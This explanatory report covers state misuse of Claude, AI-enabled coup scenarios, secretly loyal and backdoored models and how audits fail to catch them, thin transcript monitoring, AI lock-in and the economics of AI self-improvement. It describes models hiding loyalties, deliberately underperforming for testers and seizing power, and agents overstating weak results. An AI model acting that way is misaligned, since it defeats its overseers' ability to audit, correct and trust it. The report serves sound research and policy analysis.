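States used Claude to produce propaganda cheaply, but it reached many people only when the state already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user wrote daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had founded. The user supplied the pro-Russian and anti-French arguments, and Claude turned them into scripts that sounded like the work of a local journalist. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user wanted it to name real people as militants to provoke security forces into acting against them, but Claude refused. Anthropic rated the operation's reach at four on a six-point scale, the highest of the covert campaigns it described, because the station broadcast the material and other outlets repeated it.

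Material without such an outlet mostly disappeared. Anthropic matched one article for Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to write manuals, invent online characters and plan campaigns in 20 languages, and channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards published some of the material. But Anthropic could not show that the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

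A state may need to influence only a small audience if it is the right one. A user whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. The speeches were meant to sound like the words of independent witnesses and never mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic says in its overview that such testimony was delivered at a live session, but says in its description of the case that it could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

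### Weapons software

Three of the Chinese and Russian weapons cases that Anthropic reported involved designing software or systems. The most clearly military user was a Chinese defence researcher with links to institutions including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Claude helped this user build 12 versions of a program for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. The program ranked targets and assigned aircraft to them over several days of simulated fighting. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. The change shows which conflict the user had in mind, but militaries plan for many wars they never fight, and Anthropic does not report that any unit adopted the program.

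Another Chinese user, probably connected to a defence manufacturer, had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude also played a hostile reviewer, and the user revised each draft to meet its criticisms. The main gain was speed in getting a project through the bureaucracy. Claude wrote parts of the control software as well, but the manufacturer would still have to build the weapon and show that it worked at sea.

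The Russian freelancers behind the drone-swarm project wanted software that could choose targets, including people, and order an attack without human approval. They trained its image recognition on footage of fighting in Ukraine, tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. They claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were not a state body. Another Russian user, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and write emails that hid the final customer, so that European goods could reach Russia despite trade controls. Each email looked like an ordinary request for a price, which makes this kind of help especially hard for a provider to detect.

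## How a few people could use AI to seize and keep power

A government that uses AI to read its citizens' messages still needs officers to make the arrests, and officers can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. They broke into the building but used little force, and within three hours the members inside had voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

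Even a dictator depends on tax collectors, prison guards and power-station engineers, and each of them watches what the others do. A colonel who thinks a coup will fail has good reason not to join it, and the coup fails if enough colonels think this way.

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a few people who use AI in place of the human supporters they would otherwise need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that this could happen, even in an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such system exists yet, so their argument is a projection.

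### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

The argument is that a leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but whoever trains an AI system can make it obey one person. Leaders could get such systems without admitting that they were planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief sounds reasonable. Managers at an AI company might reject ethical limits on the AI systems that do its engineering because the limits slow down the work. Those systems would then follow any instruction that was not clearly illegal, including some that could later help with a coup.

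If open loyalty of this kind attracts too much attention, a plotter could hide it. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system works normally for its official owner until it has a chance to help that person or group. Unlike a human spy, a single compromised model could run as thousands of copies in many government offices.

The third danger Forethought describes is exclusive access. If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to expose and resist each other's plots. But access could narrow to a few projects because frontier training is becoming more expensive, governments might merge competing projects for security reasons, and one project might pull far ahead. Access could also narrow within a project. Many employees now need the strongest models for their research, but once AI does the research, only a few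 executives or officials may still use them. Forethought estimates that a leading company could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain.

Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. An executive whose AI engineers obey him can have them make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could then use its full abilities for him and deliberately perform worse for everyone else, including the people testing it.

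### A president and a chief executive

Forethought's scenarios for a head of state can be combined into one sequence. A popular president announces that AI will take over much of the executive branch's work, and demands systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media object, but the courts let the programme go ahead. The president now has systems that never leak or refuse, and enough of them to enforce laws that earlier governments lacked the staff to enforce. He enforces these laws mainly against his opponents. Meanwhile, the army buys robots to replace soldiers because of tension with a rival country. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. When the legislature finally resists him, the robots follow his order to close it.

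Until that last order, the president can give an ordinary reason, such as efficiency or national defence, for every step. Many of the people who help him may never intend to support a coup.

The head of an AI company starts with less formal authority but more control over how the AI is made. In Forethought's scenario, he first replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then privately tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. No human engineer is involved who could object or warn anyone. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually the armed forces adopt weapons and communications systems that the company's AI designed. These systems pass the army's tests because they behave normally until he gives the order. In another version, the company builds factories and general-purpose robots instead of supplying the military. When the government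 tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of small drones.

AI companies have already begun handing their engineers' work to AI, for ordinary commercial reasons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. People still decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model, but they see very little of what the AI does. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of these, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. The paper is concerned with AI that pursues goals of its own, but an executive's secret instructions to the AI could also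 go unread because staff review so few transcripts, particularly if the executive controlled the monitors too.

### Robots, rivals and refusals

The scenarios are least convincing where they depend on machines to use force. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to below $1. That price matters little if the robot cannot clear a building of people who resist. Forethought accepts that robots still need major technical progress, but argues that plotters would not have to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. It also describes a coup with human soldiers, in which the plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers rely on and have it tell every officer at once that the army already supports the coup.

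AI could help a plot considerably even if it replaced only some of the people involved, because anyone who knows about a plot might reveal it. If 500 people had to know in advance and each had a 1% chance of revealing the plot, it would stay secret less than 1% of the time. If AI reduced the number to 50, it would stay secret about 60% of the time. The soldiers sent out on the day could still hold back, as they did in Seoul.

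Another objection is that a plotter's rivals would have AI too. In late 2026 several companies have frontier models, and open-weight models are only months behind, so nobody is known to have the exclusive access that Forethought describes. Forethought replies that the leading companies use their newest models internally for months before release, and that a short lead could become a large one if AI starts to speed up its own development. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a president whose army obeys him, because a legislature has no soldiers of its own, however good its AI is.

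An AI system could also refuse an illegal order, and Forethought wants developers to train systems to do so. The hard part is deciding which orders are illegal. A president who declares martial law will claim that the constitution allows it. A robot at the door of parliament would have to judge that claim quickly, perhaps using information from the president's own staff. The soldiers in Seoul had the same problem, but they could reach different answers, and a few reluctant units can be enough to stop a coup. A thousand copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. They could be more dependable than human soldiers if they followed a good rule, but if the rule had a loophole, none of them would hold back. Forethought considers letting a committee interpret unclear cases, but notes that the committee could then use its authority to stage a coup itself.

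Another doubt is whether AI would be decisive. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 without it, and elected leaders have dismantled courts and electoral commissions with the help of human loyalists. In the presidential scenario, the courts give way before any robot acts, so stronger courts might help more than better-trained robots. Forethought replies that AI would matter most in stable democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers stay loyal and expect others to do the same. It adds that AI could weaken institutions that now work well. Mass unemployment could cause unrest, and a government that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as has happened in some oil-dependent countries. This reply is persuasive about military coups but less so about a gradual takeover, in which weak courts and a compliant party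 may matter more than the quality of the leader's software.

### Staying in power

A new ruler has to survive for years after a coup that may take a day. War, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years, when it lost the Second World War. China relaxed its controls after Mao Zedong died and Deng Xiaoping came to power.

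In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. In an extract on Econlib (2005), he calls succession "the key to longevity". He argues that a totalitarian state needs new leaders who still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, future leaders will encounter them and may lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither number rests on much data, and Caplan admits that his involves guesswork.

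Lock-in means a political order so stable that it can hardly be changed. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, could make extreme lock-in possible. Such a system could store a detailed description of a ruler's values. People's values drift as they age and argue, but a digital record can stay the same if the system keeps many copies in different places and compares them to repair errors. AI systems could then run the state according to the record and check that other AI systems kept following it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

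A ruler who held power through AI would no longer need an heir who shared his beliefs. AI could also make it harder for his allies to remove him. Generals and ministers can overthrow a ruler because he depends on them, but Forethought points out that he could replace even the people who helped him take power. A popular revolt would be harder too. Strikes hurt a government only if it needs the strikers, and crowds have often won because soldiers refused to shoot. A ruler with AI workers and robot soldiers would not need the strikers or face such refusals, and he might use surveillance to find the organisers before a crowd gathered.

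However, a regime could last for a very long time only if it removed nearly every threat to it. Suppose that succession, disloyal allies and revolt each give a dictatorship a 1% chance of ending in any year. It would then have about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI removed the first two threats, that chance would rise to 37%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 1 in 23,000. The total risk would have to stay below about 0.07% a year for the regime to have an even chance of lasting that long. AI could therefore make dictatorships last much longer without making them permanent.

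Foreign intervention would also remain a threat, unless the regime's country became far stronger than every other. A dictator would also struggle to be sure that his AI was loyal. His engineers might have secretly made it loyal to them, and he could miss this if secret loyalties are hard to find. Forethought also warns that an AI system with hidden goals might help someone take power and later take it for itself. Finnveden and colleagues discuss verifying loyalty, and their conclusion depends on a regime being able to do it. They claim only that this outcome would be technologically feasible, and don't predict that any ruler will achieve it.

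### Looking for secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) compares secret loyalties by how often they affect a model's behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. The simplest kind is a backdoor, which makes a model do one fixed thing when it sees a particular signal. At the other extreme, a model would look in every conversation for opportunities to help the person it secretly served, and use its own judgement about how to do so. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider simple backdoors feasible already, but think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone in this way. They expect this could change in the near future.

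In July 2025, xAI's publicly released model Grok 4 behaved in a way that crudely resembled a secret loyalty. Before answering some politically sensitive questions, it looked up the views of Elon Musk, who controls the company. xAI said it had not intended this. A released model can therefore defer to one person without its users being told. Users soon noticed because they could see the searches, but a model with a deliberate secret loyalty would not leave such an obvious sign.

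Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors could find a more deliberate loyalty. They trained three fairly small open-weight models to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would benefit this politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician. Building it took far more training examples than building a simple backdoor.

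They then tried to expose the loyalty with standard techniques that involve only talking to the model. These failed completely when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. When the auditor did know the politician, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the other techniques did much worse.

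Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 conversations from mostly harmless training sets. When about 3% of the set was poisoned, the model gave its highest rating to one poisoned conversation and two harmless ones in each sample. They argue that finding a single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But at that rate, a training set of 10 million conversations would produce about 200,000 false alarms. The poisoned conversations were also fairly easy to recognise, because they openly encouraged violence. A plotter could use subtler material, and Lamerton and Roger cite other experiments in which models picked up traits from data that looked innocuous.

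Auditors may do better if they can examine the model's internal workings. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, summarised by Lamerton and Roger, some teams searched for a hidden objective that others had trained into a model, and methods that analysed activity inside the network could recover it. Nobody has shown that these methods would work on a frontier model whose developer was trying to defeat them.

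Auditors can also narrow a search for secret loyalties more easily than a search for unintended goals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) points out that a secret loyalty must favour somebody in particular, and only a limited number of people have the means to create one. An auditor could list 50 suspects and 200 situations that might trigger the loyalty, then hold 20 conversations for each combination, or 200,000 in total. A large company could probably afford that. But the search would work only if the lists included the right suspect and the right situation, and Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search impractical.

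### Rules, audits and shared control

Forethought's first group of remedies would stop any one person from commanding too much AI. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. They would publish these rules in a model spec, which describes how a model should behave, and governments would accept similar rules in their contracts. Armies would divide their autonomous weapons among many officers, or require several people to approve a large operation and let a court veto it. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that only human soldiers should deal with a domestic uprising. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that worked without the AI's cooperation. These rules have military drawbacks, since a force that needs several approvals will react more slowly and an enemy would try to find the off-switch.

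The second group of measures is meant to guard against secret loyalties. Independent auditors would get access to a model's weights, training data and training code. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review the code, so no chief executive could change a model alone. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which would reveal any later change. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty added during training, so companies would still need the other checks.

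The auditors' own tools could also be compromised. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes research in which a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in an AI safety filter. It recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test, and buy AI from several companies. Forethought adds that having several suppliers offers little protection if they all use the same company's AI to design their products.

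Forethought's last group of remedies would share access and oversight more widely. It recommends that strategic advice from AI usually be public, so that no politician has a much better adviser than everyone else. It also recommends that several government bodies, including committees with members from all major parties, supervise AI that can design weapons. Forethought opposes merging the leading developers into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. It acknowledges that wider access increases the chance that a dangerous capability leaks to terrorists or foreign spies, but thinks access by a single person or group poses the greatest risk of a coup.

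A leader determined to take power could try to remove all of these protections. Forethought replies that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. It also says that a government cannot change a company's terms of service by itself. That is true, but a government can threaten the company or change the law. Forethought's better argument is that while nobody knows who will control the strongest AI, every powerful person has a reason to support limits on whoever does. Once somebody has a clear lead, that person no longer has the same reason.

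Outsiders would also need to know how much of a company's work people still control. Pistillo and colleagues propose that American developers tell the government directly, or disclose in public safety reports, how far they have handed review and decision-making to AI. A legislature could see from regular figures that a chief executive was replacing the people who could stop him. Public reports would be a safer protection against a president, because confidential ones might go only to officials who answer to him.

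## How AI that improves AI would work

The chief executive in Forethought's scenario depends on AI systems that can build their own successors. Such a system would work more like a research team, changing something about how developers build or run models and then testing whether the change helped. People often picture a program that gets cleverer each time it edits itself, but most of a current model's ability is in its weights, and nobody knows how to make a model generally more capable by changing those numbers by hand.

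### What AI can change

The agent's own code is the quickest part to change. An AI agent is a model plus ordinary software that gives it instructions, tools and a record of its work, and a model that can program can rewrite that software. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such experiments. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and their scores on programming tests determine which versions are kept. This comes closest to the popular picture of self-improving AI, but rewriting the software doesn't change the model's weights, so the gains run out once the software makes good use of the model.

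Changing the training method produces new weights. Developers measure progress in training methods by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute they need to reach a given capability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. An AI can look for further gains by repeatedly altering the program that trains a small model and measuring the result.

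AI can also improve training data by filtering text from the web, writing practice problems and grading a model's attempts to solve them. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing new practice material, increasingly with AI's help.

Chips are the slowest to change. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops from software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips already power better chip-design tools. But engineers need years to design a new chip and build a factory for it, while a new training method can run on existing chips within days. Most of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements made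 by AI keep accelerating AI progress without more chips.

### One round of improvement

Suppose a developer tells an AI system to halve the compute needed to train the next model. The system reads past results, proposes changes, such as a new order for the training data, and writes the code for each one. It then trains pairs of small models, one with the change and one without, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. It tries the successful changes together on larger models, since changes that help a small model may not help a large one. The developer then uses its data centre to train the successor with the changes that still work. The successor takes over the research, and if it is better at the job or cheaper to run, the next round can go faster.

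AI agents have already carried out the earlier steps on a limited problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to improve supervision and so close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments and shared the results, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also did not train a successor to themselves.

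The time a round takes depends heavily on the steps that AI does not speed up. If a round takes 100 days, 40 for thinking and programming and 60 for computing, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would still leave 60 days, making rounds only 1.7 times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, because Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

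Computing power may be a harder bottleneck to remove. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Completing a whole round of AI improvement at the frontier would therefore take far more chips than the final run uses.

### The growth model

A feedback loop does not have to speed up. Each round makes the AI researchers better, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists describe this balance with a model that Charles Jones developed in 1995 to study innovation in general:

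Growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is its percentage increase per month. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster rather than 100%, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by about 29% if labour stays the same.

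As long as people do the research, L grows only when a company hires. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A makes progress 52% faster through extra labour and 29% slower through harder ideas, or about 7% faster overall. If β is 0.75, ideas get harder more quickly, and each doubling makes progress about 10% slower. These small differences compound over successive doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

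| λ | β | r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 months | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 9.1 months | 15 months | 100 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even at r = 0.8, this happens in a little over eight years with no new chips, so a loop that is slowing down can still change a great deal. r also does not determine how fast the loop starts. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves at about double its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, but this could come from a single jump in productivity, after which progress slows again.

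Above r = 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after a finite time, about seven and a half years at r = 1.2. That cannot happen, because at some point algorithms approach the best that is physically possible and β has to rise. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this infinite case. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more realistic case, in which AI is enough to make progress accelerate, perhaps only for a while, without growth in staff or compute.

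In the model, the intelligence explosion that Good expected does not happen if r is below 1. Fully automating research then leads to a burst of progress that gradually fades. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the turning point comes when each improvement raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

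Nobody knows r precisely. One way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which gives r = 1, on the boundary. But the estimates they list for efficiency growth at the frontier range from 2.5 times a year, counting only the main stage of training, to ten times a year for the whole process. With research effort still tripling, r could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.1, which covers nearly the whole table. Research effort in this calculation also includes experimental compute, which grew during the period but would not grow in an explosion on fixed chips.

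### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, and experiments take compute. A million additional AI researchers might mostly wait for chips. They could make better use of the chips, but after that, each new idea would still take more experiments to find than the last.

Epoch AI has made this argument with a standard formula for how labour and capital combine. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the formula and disputes the conclusion:

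Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the mental work that people and AI put into research, and α is the weight given to compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The important number is ρ, which describes how well mental work can substitute for compute. When ρ is zero, more work always helps. When ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). The table uses α = 0.5.

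| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the mental work | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

Epoch pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast as today, and diminishing returns would then slow it down. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

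Forethought replies that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies mostly measure effects within about a year, before firms have reorganised around the extra labour, and AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best employee would make progress six times as fast. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the manufacturing data don't measure this effect.

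A more direct reply is that compute matters because researchers need it to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers double algorithmic efficiency, they can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of a frontier model are really informative. Forethought points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

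That history shows that near-frontier experiments were not the only thing that mattered, but total compute was rising throughout, so it does not show what happens when compute stops growing. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Some algorithms may bring their full benefit only with more training compute. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could invent excellent methods and be unable to exploit them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their companies kept buying more chips. Under a long shortage, they might look for methods that suit small models.

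Forethought's last main argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. It considers a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, because unlimited expert attention could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every piece of software. Forethought formed this judgement partly in conversation with AI researchers, and it acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. It concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range the bottleneck would hardly matter early on. By its own formula, though, a thousandfold increase in mental work makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, which is already a large difference.

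The ceiling also depends on α, which has received less attention than ρ. Setting α to 0.5 gives compute and mental work equal weight. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, each input's weight should roughly match its share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 8, which would considerably strengthen Epoch's case. However, some of that two-thirds goes to things other than compute, and spending on a single model may not reflect spending on research as a whole.

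Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI will at some point raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Better data have not narrowed that range much. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to estimate how well one substitutes for the other at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

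A company can also increase its compute. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This economic loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it is slower and easier to see because it involves building data centres and power stations.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

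The most detailed public figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from Anthropic, which sells the AI in question. It reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude now writing most of the code. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

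Claude's progress is clearest where a computer can check the result. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on a real training run.

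Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Real research contains an unknown mix of both kinds of moment, so the test is better evidence that models are improving than that they have caught up with researchers.

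### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate to check whether progress is already self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress holds a steady pace only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. A larger increase would make progress accelerate.

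The actual figure appears to be about 9% per point, which is a fourfold gain spread over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents did not clearly benefit engineers. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. The loop contributes to progress, but on this estimate it could not sustain an acceleration without more people and chips.

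This calculation is rough, and it was presented as such. The fourfold gain is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the figure would be only about 4% a point. The staff were also rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But the figure could instead be too low, because an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the listed estimates, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already pass it. However, research effort has probably been growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal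 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but little reassurance about the next few years. Forecasters have disagreed widely. In a METR survey of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help, though such automation need not lead to acceleration.

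### Research without a fixed target

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to decide for itself what would count as an answer. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but not yet published, so an agent could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 to spend on the model, additional compute for experiments and full web access. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's work.

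The human graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming without human help and had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the problems the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time left and more than half the model budget unspent.

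Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software. Stronger models have come out since. The result is good evidence about what mid-2026 agents could do alone in a week, but much weaker evidence about what a company can do when its researchers correct the agents every few hours.

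Anthropic and Kirgis and colleagues agree that AI's judgement still falls short, but they draw different lessons from this. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI without good judgement could therefore do much of the work while people chose directions. This is plausible for engineering, but the gains may not continue. Cunningham and colleagues describe another METR experiment, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no progress once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

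AI that helps with only part of the work may therefore produce a brief speed-up rather than an explosion. If training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient unless AI also improved the other one. Abilities could also improve unevenly. AI might become very good at the programming and optimisation that improve its own test scores, but remain mediocre at work that can't be checked automatically. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still matter outside the laboratory, because software development is among the easiest tasks to check.

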